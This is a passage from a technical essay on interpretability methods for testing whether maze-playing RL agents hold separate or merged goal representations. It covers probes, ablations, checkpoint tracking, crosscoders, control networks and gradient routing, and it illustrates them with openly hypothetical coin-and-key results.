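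Saha and colleagues built a general search for such combinations and applied it to networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. They focused on two tasks with nothing in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. They scored each separation with an index that accounts for both selective and collateral damage. In networks with tanh units, whose activity ranges from −1 to 1, removing sets of units gave an index of 0.00. The index rose to 0.37 when the search could rotate the space of activations, and to 0.47 when it could use more general linear transformations. Driscoll and colleagues had also concluded that their tanh networks had clusters that didn't line up with single units.

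In networks with softplus units, whose activity is never negative, Saha and colleagues found a clear separation even by unit, with an index of 0.59. Many maze networks replace negative totals with zero, so their channels may also line up with their goals fairly well. But a low separation score from channels alone is weak evidence of merging, so the researcher should repeat the removal with directions before drawing a conclusion.

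A flexible search might also create a separation that the network doesn't use. Saha and colleagues limited how far their transformations could distort the space, tested the removals on new data and ran control experiments. They concluded that the separation was already there. In the maze, the researcher can also test whether the search separates coins in even-numbered layouts from coins in odd-numbered ones. If it does, its separation of coins from keys is weak evidence of separate goals in the network.

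Rotation can't separate two targets coded in a single channel, because a single number has no second direction to rotate into. The score therefore stays low even though the agent's behaviour distinguishes the two targets.

Resampling can distinguish this from merging. In a conflict level with a red frame, the researcher replaces the channel's activations with those recorded when the same level has a blue frame. If the channel uses different activation strengths for different targets, the agent should switch from the coin to the key. If the channel only marks where small objects are, the swap should make no difference, because the objects are in the same places. Unlike most of the offsets that redirected the Heist agent, this swap keeps the channel within its usual range.

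### Does a part hold a belief or a motive?

An agent that stops fetching coins after a removal may have lost interest in them, or it may no longer know where they are. Mini and colleagues' work on the cheese channels left this question open. The coin-and-key maze makes it easier to answer, because a coin can be visible in a context where the agent doesn't want it.

The test requires an agent that usually ignores a lone coin in a maze with a blue frame. The researcher first confirms that a linear probe can still read the coin's position, then replaces the candidate part's activations with those from a version of the maze that has a red frame and the coin on a different square. The agent's destination then indicates what information the part carries.

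| What the part carries | Agent in a red room | Agent in a blue room |
|---|---|---|
| Only the coin's position | Goes to the copied position | Still ignores the coin |
| The pull towards the coin | Goes to the copied position | Goes to the copied position |
| The colour of the frame | Goes to the real coin, as before | Goes to the real coin |

For example, the swap might send the agent to the copied position in 70 per cent of red rooms. If it does so in only 4 per cent of blue rooms, the part probably encodes the agent's belief about where the coin is, and a later part determines whether the agent acts on it. If the figure for blue rooms is 65 per cent, the part carries the motive.

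A part that carries both the coin's position and the frame's colour would give the same result as one that carries the pull. To rule this out, the researcher can copy the activations from a red room with no coin. A part that carries the frame's colour may then send the agent to the real coin, depending on how it represents the coin's absence, while a part that carries only the pull should have no effect.

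Agents trained without two-object rooms may fetch coins on any frame, leaving no context for the test. The alternative is to look for a change that weakens coin-seeking in red rooms while a probe trained before the change can still read the coin's position in later layers. This is weaker evidence, because the probe may be reading a copy that the rest of the network doesn't use.

The result affects how to interpret the separation score. An agent may well represent coins and keys in different channels but approach both from a single motive, a general attraction to objects. Its score would be high in an early layer and low in a later one. A researcher who looked only at the early layer would mistake the agent's separate beliefs about coins and keys for separate values.

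### A value or a gate?

A part of the network that works as a gate, in the sense of the earlier formula, is easy to mistake for a value because changing it can turn coin-seeking on or off. But a value pulls the agent towards a target, while a gate affects which pull prevails.

If a researcher removes the coin value, the agent should no longer fetch coins in any level. If the researcher removes the gate instead, the agent should still be able to fetch a lone coin or a lone key, but its choices in conflict levels should no longer depend on the frame. Swapping the gate's activations between a red and a blue version of a conflict level should reverse the agent's choice, wherever the two objects are.

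This assumes that removing the gate leaves both values active. In the networks with 20 tasks, the input for one of the context-dependent tasks strongly inhibited the units that served the other. Removing a gate that works by inhibition leaves both values active. But if a value can act only when the gate excites it, removing the gate switches the value off, which looks exactly like removing the value itself. The researcher should therefore set the gate to its red and blue states in turn, as well as removing it.

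Driscoll and colleagues showed how much a network's behavior can change when only its gates change. They trained networks on every task but one, froze the networks, and then trained only the input that signalled the missing task. The networks learned it quickly if they had already learned the steps it required. Similarly, further training could make the maze agent abandon keys by closing a gate while leaving the key value intact. Before concluding that the coin value has replaced the key value, the researcher should try to reopen the gate. If the agent starts to fetch keys again, the key value had only been inactive.

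Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add and multiply, then kept only the weights for one operation. The feedforward network tended to perform that operation whatever the instruction. An LSTM, a second type of network, tended to give invalid answers instead, which suggests that its two operations were more intertwined. An equivalent test in the maze would keep only the coin part and the parts needed for navigation, then check whether the agent fetches coins even when the frame is blue.

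### How these tests can mislead

A probe may succeed because it has learned the task itself, not because the network represents the answer in a useful form. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe on a control task that only a probe could have learned. In their language experiments, they gave each word a random label, which the probe had to memorise. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. For identifying parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as multilayer ones but more selective.

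*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure (2020)* agrees that probes need controls but criticises this control task. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label. The control may therefore be too easy and too unlike the real task to be a fair comparison.

A better control tests for the specific shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers (2026)* used probes to predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would help it when copied into another run. Early states helped more often than late ones, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on them. All 50 main probes did better than their controls,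 by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

A probe for coins in the maze could succeed by detecting the red frame instead. To check for this shortcut, the researcher can shuffle the labels among rooms with the same frame colour and see how much accuracy remains. But even a highly selective probe, like the earlier probes for cheese, shows only that the information is available in the network. The researcher can use probes to choose which parts of the network to test, then remove those parts to see whether they matter.

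Copying activations along a single direction can also change the agent's behavior through an activation that doesn't normally affect it. Suppose activation u is 1 in rooms where the agent pursues a coin and −1 in other rooms, but no later layer uses it. A second activation, d, would send the agent to the coin if it were 1, but it is always 0 in ordinary play. A search for a direction that controls coin-seeking might find the sum u + d. In a coin room, (u, d) is (1, 0), and in another room it is (−1, 0). Copying the sum from the coin room into the other room, while leaving the difference u − d unchanged, gives (0, 1). The agent now heads for the coin because d is 1.

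Copying u and d separately reveals the problem, because neither copy has any effect alone. No later layer uses u, and d is 0 in both rooms. In a real network, the researcher can split the direction into a component that affects the next layer and one that does not, then test each alone. If the effect appears only when both change together, the direction probably plays no part in ordinary coin-seeking.

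Backup pathways cause the opposite problem, because removing a part that matters can change little. Barez and colleagues note that many behaviours depend on several redundant pathways, so it is hard to show that any one of them is necessary. If two groups of channels can each sustain coin-seeking, silencing either one might reduce it by 5 points, while silencing both reduces it by 60. After each removal, the researcher should search the damaged network for more candidates, and continue until coin-seeking collapses or no candidates are left.

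A backup pathway can also make one value look like two. Suppose the agent has one value for both objects, plus a spare pathway that works only for keys. Removing the part that holds the shared value would stop the agent from fetching coins but not keys, so that part would seem specific to coins. The researcher can check by keeping that part and removing the other candidates. If the agent still fetches keys, the part is not specific to coins.

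Setting a channel to zero can push the network into a state that never occurs in play, because zero is an extreme value for some channels. Replacing activations with ones recorded in another room keeps each within its normal range, but the combination may still be unusual because the rest of the network is processing a different room. The mismatch is small if the two rooms differ only in the object. The researcher should also check that the agent can still reach the exit after a swap between two rooms that differ in some irrelevant way.

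The size of a part is a poor guide to its importance. In Csordás and colleagues' experiment, multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, although the network performed both almost perfectly. A target that is harder to recognise may likewise take up more of the maze network, and one that the agent learned first may use more channels because training on the other had not yet begun. The coin part could therefore be several times as large as the key part even if the agent values both equally. Comparing the losses after removing each part avoids this mistake, provided that each part has its own random control of the same size. Reversing the order in which the agent learns the objects would show how much that order contributes to the difference in size.

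## Following goal representations from checkpoint to checkpoint

Suppose the removal tests give the finished coin-and-key agent a separation score of 0.1, and its choices ignore the colour of the frame. The agent seems to have one value that covers both objects. It may once have had two values that merged, or it may have had a single broad value all along. The researcher can find out which only by repeating the tests on earlier checkpoints, and must be able to tell a change in the agent's values from a change in how the network encodes them. All results below for the coin-and-key agent are invented.

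### Choosing the checkpoints

Behaviour often changes fastest early in training, but if a run of 10 million steps has 50 evenly spaced checkpoints, only five fall in the first million steps. If the first checkpoint is saved at 100,000 steps and each later one at a step count about 10 per cent higher than the last, 25 fall in the first million. But the final gap is then about 900,000 steps, which could hide a late change. Using the 10 per cent rule with a maximum gap of 200,000 steps avoids both problems and takes about 70 checkpoints. Even then, a short-lived event like the temporary takeover in the three-weight model could fall between two checkpoints.

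Differences between neighbouring checkpoints can also be temporary. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes two reinforcement learning runs whose scores on a quick 19-point test ranged from 14 to 19 and fluctuated between nearby checkpoints. The developers used the test to find the best checkpoints to release. Selecting checkpoints this way makes sense for a product, but a researcher who picked those with the clearest separation between coins and keys would get a misleading history of how the goal representations developed.

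It would be better to run the quick behavioural tests on every checkpoint and the slower removal tests on a schedule fixed in advance, with extra tests before and after any sudden change in behaviour. At each scheduled point, the researcher can save three checkpoints a few updates apart. If their separation scores are 0.55, 0.72 and 0.61, a rise from 0.6 to 0.7 over the next million steps could just be variation between neighbouring checkpoints.

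### Refitting a probe or carrying it forward

Suppose a linear probe predicts which quarter of the maze contains the coin, so chance accuracy is 25 per cent. At each later checkpoint, the researcher can train a new probe to test whether the information is still available, or reuse the old one to test whether the network still encodes it in the same way. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe trained at one checkpoint becomes less accurate at others, because the network may represent the same thing along different directions.

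Doing both gives a transfer table. The numbers here are percentages of correct predictions on new mazes.

| Probe trained at | Tested at 1M steps | Tested at 2M | Tested at 5M | Tested at 10M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M steps | 70 | 61 | 34 | 30 |
| 2M steps | 58 | 92 | 47 | 41 |
| 5M steps | 31 | 45 | 95 | 93 |
| 10M steps | 29 | 40 | 92 | 96 |

The diagonal rises from 70 to 96, so the coin's position became easier to read as training went on. The probes from 5 and 10 million steps work almost equally well on each other's checkpoints, so the code had largely settled by 5 million. Neither works well on the two earlier checkpoints, so the code changed between 2 and 5 million steps. Someone who used only the 2-million-step probe on later checkpoints would see its accuracy fall from 92 to 41 per cent and might conclude that the network no longer encoded the coin's position.

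The change in the table may not matter, because the network may have kept the same information and merely rotated it. To check, the researcher can fit a linear map from the later activations to the earlier ones, using the same mazes at both checkpoints but no labels for the coin's position. If the old probe works again on mapped activations from new mazes, the change is mostly a rotation.

Another option is to swap parts of the network between checkpoints. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which follows language models through their initial training, swaps readouts to help separate changes in the model's hidden states from changes in how the final step reads them. In the maze, the researcher could feed the output of one checkpoint's early layers into the later layers of another. If this hybrid still fetches coins, the two checkpoints use compatible codes.

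Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, show how a probe's results across checkpoints can mislead even when the researcher refits the probe at each one. They recorded expert agents that visited coloured squares in a set order on a 7 by 7 grid. They then trained a six-layer network to predict the agents' next moves, without rewards or labels for the current subgoal. Each of the four subgoals was to visit two particular colours in a row.

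The researchers froze the network at various points in its training and fitted probes for the current subgoal at every layer. Accuracy rose from about 30 per cent in the early layers to about 50 per cent around the middle. These figures are low partly because the probes had to predict the subgoal at every step, including early ones when the agent's moves still fit several subgoals. Near the output, accuracy declined once the network had trained for more than 100,000 steps.

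Despite that decline in the probes near the network's output, another test suggested that its representation of subgoals was becoming more useful. The researchers trained small linear changes to the activations, one for each subgoal, that made the network pursue that subgoal. They then switched these on in sequence to solve longer tasks with the subgoals in new orders. This generally worked better in networks with more training, and it worked best when the changes were made in the middle layers. The probes near the output may have got worse because the last layer needs little beyond the next move.

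These networks learned by imitation, so the study doesn't show how goals change under reinforcement. But it is a good reason to probe several layers of the coin-and-key agent, and to run an intervention when a probe score falls.

### The time course of each outcome

At each checkpoint, the researcher needs each target's own effect and the separation score, which compares the damage a removal does to its own target with the damage it does to the other. The own effects below are in percentage points of success lost. Each cell lists the values at an early, a middle and a late checkpoint.

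| Outcome | Own effect for coins | Own effect for keys | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | 35, 58, 60 | 30, 55, 57 | 0.70, 0.85, 0.90 |
| Takeover by the coin value | 35, 60, 62 | 30, 24, 6 | 0.70, 0.70, none |
| Merging | 35, 58, 60 | 30, 55, 58 | 0.70, 0.40, 0.10 |
| Shared coding | 35, 58, 60 | 30, 55, 57 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 |

A takeover shows up as a drop in the own effect for keys. By the end, the agent has almost no key-seeking left to lose, so this effect is below the 20-point minimum and the separation score isn't useful. In a merger, both own effects stay high, but the separation score falls because removing either goal's representation increasingly damages the pursuit of both goals.

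Shared coding may also develop late, when a network that started with separate parts packs both targets into the same channels. The score then falls just as it does under merging, so the researcher again needs the behavioural tests to distinguish the two. The score can also start low and rise, for example if the agent first learns to fetch any object and only later develops coexisting values for coins and keys.

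The effect of removing a goal's part on success at that goal is hard to compare across checkpoints because the drop can't exceed the agent's success rate before the removal. Suppose removing the coin part lowers an early agent's success rate from 40 to 5 per cent, and a late agent's from 95 to 35 per cent. The drop has grown from 35 to 60 percentage points, but the share of success that depends on this part has fallen from 88 to 63 per cent, possibly because the late agent has developed a backup pathway. The researcher should therefore report the success rate before each removal as well as the drop.

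A network may also change internally before its behaviour changes. The best-studied example is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but generalises to new ones only much later. As Barez and colleagues explain, in networks that learn modular arithmetic, the mechanism that generalises grows gradually while performance on new examples stays flat. Performance jumps once that mechanism dominates and the network has removed its memorised solution. Similarly, a pathway for gold objects could grow while the agent still behaves as if it had two values, so the separation score might fall before the agent starts fetching gold stars in rooms without a frame. However, researchers have nearly always found such early signs by looking back from a finished mechanism they already understood. Predicting the change in behaviour before testing the later checkpoints would be stronger evidence.

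### When units change roles

Removing units can work at one checkpoint but fail at the next because other units now perform the same function. Barez and colleagues describe language models in which the components that carried out an algorithm changed while the algorithm persisted. Other studies in their survey found that the direction representing a feature kept drifting after its meaning was established and stabilized only later. The channels of the key-collecting agent in Heist also changed in detail between checkpoints.

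Suppose removing ten channels lowers the coin-and-key agent's coin-seeking score by 60 points at 2 million steps but by only 15 at 5 million. If a new search at 5 million finds eight other channels whose removal reduces the score by 58 points, coin-seeking has moved to different channels but has not weakened. The researcher should therefore repeat the search at every checkpoint as well as retest the old channels.

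Repeated searches don't show which late feature corresponds to which early one. Training a separate sparse autoencoder for each checkpoint doesn't solve this, because autoencoders that start from different seeds learn partly different features, which makes matching them error-prone. *Learning to Read Out* therefore uses a crosscoder, a single dictionary of features fitted to all the checkpoints at once. For an input x, the activations at checkpoint t are approximately

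bₜ + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) × dᵢₜ

Here bₜ is a constant, fᵢ(x) measures how active feature i is for that input, and dᵢₜ is the vector the feature adds to the activations at checkpoint t. fᵢ(x) is the same for every checkpoint, but dᵢₜ can change. If dᵢₜ changes direction while its length stays the same, the feature has drifted. If its length grows from near zero, the feature has emerged during training.

Merging might then appear as two features, one for coins and one for keys, that shrink while a feature for gold objects grows. In the version used in *Learning to Read Out*, however, multiplying all of a feature's lengths by the same number leaves the fit unchanged, so only relative changes in its length are meaningful. A researcher could say that the coin feature had fallen to a fifth of its peak length, but not that it was longer than the key feature.

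Because each feature's activity is shared across checkpoints, a crosscoder also has trouble when the contexts that activate a value change. If the network responds to coins only in red rooms at first and in every room later, no single feature fits both checkpoints. The crosscoder will probably use two features, and it will look as if a new value has replaced the old one, even though the same value has only become active in more situations.

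A feature can also be prominent without affecting what the network does. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) fitted crosscoders to pairs and triplets of checkpoints from language-model training and compared each feature's causal effect across them. For example, a feature that detects the word fragment "-ans" had relative effects of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 at three successive checkpoints. The crosscoders reconstructed the activations well even for early checkpoints. When the checkpoints were further apart, more features were never active and the reconstructions were slightly worse, which is another reason to avoid wide gaps.

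*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) also uses a crosscoder, comparing a language model that learned to use tools through reinforcement with the model it started from. Comparing only these two models can't show when a feature appeared or whether it replaced another. When the researchers replaced the trained model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions, its rate of correct tool use rose from 19 to 50 per cent on average, before they had removed any features. In the maze, the right baseline for a removal is therefore the agent running on the full reconstruction, since reconstruction alone may change its behaviour.

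### A corner habit that gave way to the cheese

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) tracked one goal replacing another during training. A mouse in an open 11-by-11 grid earns +1 for reaching the cheese, with later rewards counting for less. The cheese is on a random square in a fraction α of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. The run they show in most detail has α = 0.6, which puts the cheese in the corner about 40 per cent of the time, although they give the figure as about a third in their graph's caption.

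The network has 15 convolutional layers, like the one in the cheese mazes. It trained with a basic policy gradient method with no critic or other baseline, for about 8,100 updates, each using 9,600 parallel copies of the environment.

Training went through three main phases. In the first, the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. In the second, it still moved only up and left but passed through the cheese if the cheese lay on its way to the corner. In the third, it went straight to the cheese, wherever the cheese was. The policy changed little within each phase and fairly quickly between them.

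The second phase lasted a long time considering how much reward the mouse missed. A mouse that never moves down or right can't reach the cheese in about 71 per cent of random placements. With α = 0.6, it fails in about 42 per cent of all episodes. Yet after 2,000 updates, the mouse had still not learned to seek the cheese wherever it was.

Elliott and colleagues measured performance by regret, the gap between the agent's average return and the best possible one. The mouse and cheese can be in only 14,520 arrangements, so they could calculate regret exactly. Regret dropped sharply at each transition, while the local learning coefficient, their measure of the network's complexity, rose.

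### Measuring the network's complexity

The local learning coefficient depends on how freely the weights can change without increasing regret. In a network with two weights, for example, regret might grow with the square of each weight's distance from its best value. The settings with regret below a small amount ε then form a disc whose area is proportional to ε. If only one weight affects regret, these settings form a strip whose area is proportional to the square root of ε. The coefficient is the exponent of ε, which is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip. A lower coefficient means that more settings work almost equally well, and the network is simpler in this sense.

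No one can calculate this exactly for a large network, so Elliott and colleagues estimated it with a random walk. Starting from a checkpoint, they repeatedly changed the weights in a direction that lowered regret, added random noise and pulled the weights back towards where they started. The estimate is

coefficient = nβ × (average regret during the walk − regret at the checkpoint)

With nβ set to 1,000, an average rise in regret of 0.028 gives a coefficient of 28. Across 25 runs with α = 0.6 and a discount factor of 0.98, the coefficient averaged 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. The standard deviation in the third phase was 85, so a single estimate is imprecise.

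The settings for the walk also matter. Regret is capped because no episode can return more than 1, so an average rise of 0.33 is large. If the walk strays so far that the network plays like an arbitrary policy, the estimate is weak evidence about the checkpoint. Elliott and colleagues warn of this and chose their settings to avoid it.

The estimates also take a lot of compute. Each checkpoint took about five GPU hours to measure, compared with about three for an entire training run. At that rate, measuring 50 checkpoints in each of the 120 coin-and-key runs would take 30,000 GPU hours, so it would be more realistic to measure only a few selected runs.

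The theory behind the measure explains why a simple policy might come first. It describes an idealised learner that favours regions of weights where

n × regret + coefficient × log n

is low, with n the number of episodes it has seen. With few episodes, a simple policy can win despite its higher regret. As n grows, the regret term matters more, and at some point the learner switches to a more complex policy that earns more.

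The theory predicts the direction of change but not its timing. The second phase has about 0.37 more regret than the third, by a rough calculation from the episodes in which the mouse can't reach the cheese. Together with the average coefficients, this implies the idealised learner would switch after about 4,500 episodes, less than half the number the real network saw in one update. The real network took thousands of updates to switch. Elliott and colleagues draw only qualitative predictions from the theory and say its precise relationship to actual training remains an open question.

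The experiments also varied α from 0.4 to 0.7 and the discount factor from 0.97 to 0.99, with 14 or 15 seeds for each of the 12 combinations. The first phase always came early. The second came later when the discount factor was higher, and at 0.99 it never appeared for α = 0.6 or 0.7. In those runs, the mouse went directly from moving up and left at random to seeking the cheese. Whether an intermediate goal appears can therefore depend on a setting that doesn't affect which targets earn reward.

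### What the corner experiment says about values

The mouse's choices stopped showing the corner habit in training levels where the cheese was often away from the corner. Mini and colleagues' agent, which had trained only with cheese near the top-right corner, still tended to go there. The comparison suggests that a location habit need not last if it regularly reduces the agent's reward, although the two experiments also differ in their mazes and training methods.

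The corner was never rewarded for its own sake, so this isn't quite a takeover of one value by another. It also resembles merging, since "go to the cheese" covers the old target whenever the cheese is in the corner. The mouse's choices don't show whether the corner habit is gone or only outweighed. A simple test would be to remove the cheese from the grid. If a mouse from a late checkpoint then heads for the top left, some of the old habit remains.

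The rise in complexity can't show how many values the mouse has. The coefficient is a single number for the whole network, and it would rise if the network added a second value or if it replaced a crude value with a more detailed one. In this experiment, it more than doubled when the mouse went from a habit of going to the corner and getting nearby cheese to a policy that one goal could describe.

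A falling coefficient is also poor evidence of merging. In every run, the coefficient declined gradually during the third phase, although the policy hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute this to the network finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. In the coin-and-key agent, a similar fall could come from two values merging or from each becoming simpler on its own.

Barez and colleagues describe a method that may help, which estimates the coefficient for only some of a network's weights or on only some of its data. In a small language model, it distinguished the roles of different components without researchers specifying those roles in advance. For the coin-and-key agent, a researcher could vary only the weights of the coin part and measure regret separately in red and blue rooms. If the values coexist, these weights should matter much more in red rooms than in blue ones.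 However, the method takes a lot of computation, and researchers have so far demonstrated it only on toy models.

In a related test, Elliott and colleagues estimated the coefficient only on levels with the cheese in the corner. The agent earns full reward on these levels in both the second and third phases, so regret can't distinguish the two phases. The estimates still often jumped or changed slope at the transition, though they varied much more than before. Learning about cheese elsewhere had apparently changed how the network solved the corner levels. Likewise, if the coefficient for red rooms changed while the agent was learning about keys, that would show that the two pursuits share some weights, but not that they share a value.

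### Other things that change with time

A history can also mislead because of changes that have little to do with values, such as changes in what the agent sees. As its policy improves, the agent visits different squares and spends less time lost, so activations recorded during play would change even if the network responded to each picture as before. The researcher should record activations on the same set of pictures at every checkpoint. The set should include pictures from early and late play, because a late agent may rarely meet the situations where its old habits still operate.

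Success also reduces the pressure to change. An agent that always fetches the coin in red rooms gets almost no useful updates from those rooms, so its coin value may stay constant for the rest of training only because little pushed it to change. Language-model training has the same problem. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) uses a recipe that samples eight answers to each programming problem and discards groups in which every answer earns the same reward. If a model solves a problem 95 per cent of the time, all eight answers are correct in about 66 per cent of groups, and those groups are discarded. If it solves the problem 99 per cent of the time, this happens in about 92 per cent of groups.

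Discarding these groups shifts training towards problems the model has not yet mastered. Doing the same in the maze would gradually replace red rooms with blue ones and undo the fixed schedule. The researcher can instead keep every room and record how much each colour contributes to the updates. If red rooms have contributed almost nothing for the last 5 million steps and coin-seeking has persisted over that period, its persistence is weak evidence that the value is hard to replace or merge.

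Forgetting is harder to separate from takeover, particularly when red and blue rooms come in blocks. Relearning speed is one clue, and a crosscoder may provide another. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses crosscoders to track how a network's features change as it learns a sequence of tasks. If the coin feature survives a blue block but the agent ignores coins, later layers may have stopped using the feature. If it has disappeared, the network has probably lost the ability to recognise coins as well as the tendency to pursue them. Neither result alone would show that the learned value for keys caused the loss.

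If the agent fails to acquire a key value late in training, its coin value might be blocking it, or the network might have become slower to learn anything new. Barez and colleagues report that poor data early in training can cause permanent deficits that the same data would not cause later, so timing can matter even when total training is the same. To test for a general loss of learning ability, the researcher can reward the late checkpoint for an unrelated target, such as a new kind of exit, and compare its progress with that of a fresh network. If the late network learns to use the exit quickly but still ignores keys, such a loss probably doesn't explain the failure.

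Stopping too early is perhaps the easiest mistake. In the corner experiment, the mouse's policy was stable for long periods before it changed again. Grokking shows that a network can keep changing after it reaches a high training score. No fixed number of steps guarantees that an arrangement is final, but the researcher can continue a few runs for several times as long as the rest and report how many change.

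Branching a run can show when its outcome became hard to change. The researcher makes several copies of one checkpoint and continues training each with a different random order of levels. In the work that Barez and colleagues review, copies made early in training could end in quite different solutions, while later copies tended to end in closely related ones. Suppose five of ten copies made at 1 million steps end with merged values and five with separate ones, but all ten made at 3 million steps end with merged values. The outcome was then still open at 1 million steps and probably settled by 3 million, even if the merger didn't show in the agent's choices until 6 million.

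## Control networks with a known answer, and a rule for deciding

A separation score of 0.1 means little until someone shows that the same procedure gives a high score when two values are separate. The search may have missed the right channels, or the removals may damage both pursuits in any network. The researcher therefore has to try every test first on networks whose structure is known.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that methods for explaining how networks work are hard to validate when nobody knows which algorithm a network uses. They trained a set of language-model-style networks to contain known circuits, then used them to evaluate existing circuit-finding methods. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) says the usual standards for judging such explanations are ad hoc. The coin-and-key game is simple enough to build control networks for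 by hand. All results below for these controls are invented.

### Building the answer in

The first control has two separate policies and a switch. One network receives the walls, the agent and round objects as input, and trains on coins. Another receives long objects instead of round ones, and trains on keys. A hand-written switch reads the frame and uses the coin network's moves in red rooms and the key network's in blue ones. Whenever there is an exit, a third network chooses the moves. Since neither of the first two networks can detect the other's target, a sound test should give a separation score near 1.

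Real agents probably use the same navigation for both objects, so this control may be too easy. A harder version has a single route-finding network that steers the agent to whatever square is marked in its "target" grid. One link copies the coin's position into that grid in red rooms, and another copies the key's position in blue rooms. The two pursuits share almost the whole network, but removing one link stops the agent from pursuing that link's object and leaves the other pursuit intact. If a test gives the right answer on the easy version and the wrong one here, it is counting shared navigation as a shared value.

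The second control network has one broad value. It is rewarded for reaching any gold object, and its input shows gold objects but not their shapes or the frame. It can't distinguish a coin from a key, so it can't value them separately.

For the third control, an ordinary network trains on both rewards, but the researcher withdraws the reward for keys after a fifth of the training. From then on, blue rooms also contain an exit that gives reward, so the agent loses reward by fetching the key. Without that loss, key-seeking might persist. The run is useful only if the agent stops fetching lone keys, and even then the key value may survive behind a closed gate.

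A series of hand-built networks can remove that doubt. The researcher starts with the version that has two links, weakens the key link in 20 steps, and then deletes it, which gives a takeover with a known time course. In a second series, the researcher leaves the key link intact but closes its gate, so the key value is inactive but still there. In a third, the researcher gradually replaces both links with one that copies the position of any gold object, which gives a known merger.

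### Copying a control into an ordinary network

Anyone who inspects these controls can see the answer in the wiring, so the fourth kind is a set of copies. To make a copy, the researcher records the moves a hand-built control makes in many rooms and trains an ordinary convolutional network to reproduce them.

This training constrains only the moves, so a copy of the two-link control might learn one pathway where the original had two. The risk is greater if the copy starts from small weights, which favoured shared solutions in Saxe and colleagues' experiments. If the copy then gets a low separation score, either the test failed or the copying changed the structure.

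Gupta and colleagues' training method can avoid this problem. It trains a network to match the internal steps of a chosen algorithm as well as its outputs, and prevents units outside the intended circuit from affecting the output. The resulting networks kept the circuits of the hand-compiled networks they started from but looked more realistic.

In the maze, the researcher could assign ten channels to the coin link and ten to the key link. During training, the researcher would sometimes replace the coin channels' activations with those from another room and make the equivalent swap in the hand-built control, then penalise the copy if its moves differed from the control's. The same method could produce a shared-coding control.

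Besides checking the swaps used in training, the researcher should test the copy on new swaps and removals, and keep it only if silencing the assigned channels has nearly the same effect as deleting the link in the original. Shuffling the order of the channels, together with the weights that read them, then hides the layout without changing any output. Whoever runs the tests should receive the shuffled copies without labels.

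Some copies that match only the moves are still useful. If the tests work on the constrained copies but a moves-only copy scores 0.2, copying probably changed its structure.

### Confining each value with gradient routing

Copies learn by imitation, and may have a tidier internal structure than networks trained on rewards. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that lets the researcher choose which part of a network learns from which experience. This can give a network trained by reinforcement a partly known structure.

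Ordinary training works backwards from the outcome to calculate how each unit contributed to it. Gradient routing multiplies some of the links in that calculation by a number α, which can differ from one example to the next:

routed gradient at unit v = Σᵤ α(v, u) × routed gradient at u × ∂u/∂v

The sum covers every unit u that v feeds into. Setting α to 1 everywhere gives ordinary training, and setting it to 0 on a link blocks learning through that link. α doesn't affect the forward calculation, which produces the agent's move.

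In the coin-and-key agent, the procedure would go like this:

1. The researcher reserves one group of channels in a middle layer for coins and another for keys.
2. The agent plays a red room with the whole network active.
3. The update from that room changes the coin group and the shared layers but leaves the key group alone. If the gradients are 0.3 for a coin weight, 0.2 for a key weight and 0.1 for a shared weight, the routed gradients are 0.3, 0 and 0.1.
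4. Blue rooms do the reverse, and rooms with only an exit change just the shared layers.
5. After training, the researcher silences each group in turn to check that the intended pursuit disappears and the other survives.

Cloud and colleagues tried the method on an agent in a 5 by 5 grid with two special squares, a diamond and a ghost. Reaching either gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode. The policy contained two expert networks and a gate that set how much each contributed. In a fraction of episodes, the researchers could tell which square the agent had reached. In those episodes, they updated only the matching expert and also trained the gate to favour it. In the remaining episodes, they updated everything as usual.

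At the end, they forced the gate to use only the diamond expert, and scored the agent +1 for diamonds and −1 for ghosts. The agent performed reasonably well even with only 1 per cent of squares labelled, and at 5 per cent it did about as well as ordinary methods with six times as much labelling. It almost never went out of its way to reach the ghost, but it would walk onto a ghost that lay on the shortest path to the diamond.

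Two further comparisons bear on whether separate values last. When the researchers kept the routing but fixed the gate at an even mix, the experts specialised somewhat early on, but on average the effect faded as training continued. A gate without routing didn't produce reliable specialisation either. So separation imposed by training can fade if nothing determines when each part is active. However, the experiment measured specialisation through the agent's returns and didn't show what replaced the specialised experts.

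The two experts each saw the whole grid, so each could contain its own navigation as well as its own target. Cloud and colleagues distinguish a capability, such as finding the way to a red tile, from a disposition, the further processing that makes the agent go there. They expect dispositions to be easier to confine, because different behaviours often need the same capabilities. But removing a disposition may leave the rest of the network controlling the agent in situations it never handled in training. In the maze, this could cause a sudden loss of key-seeking after the coin group is removed, so the exit task matters here too.

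### How well does the confinement hold?

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found two weaknesses in the original form of routing in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Blocking the gradient at a unit's activation also changes the updates to everything before it, and some of the weights that carry the unit's output onwards can still learn. Their version calculates all the gradients normally, then sets those of the protected weights to zero. *Selective modularity*, a research agenda, explains that this milder intervention can cover more layers with less harm to performance. Both works also recommend training the network part of the time with the removable section switched off, so that the rest works on its own.

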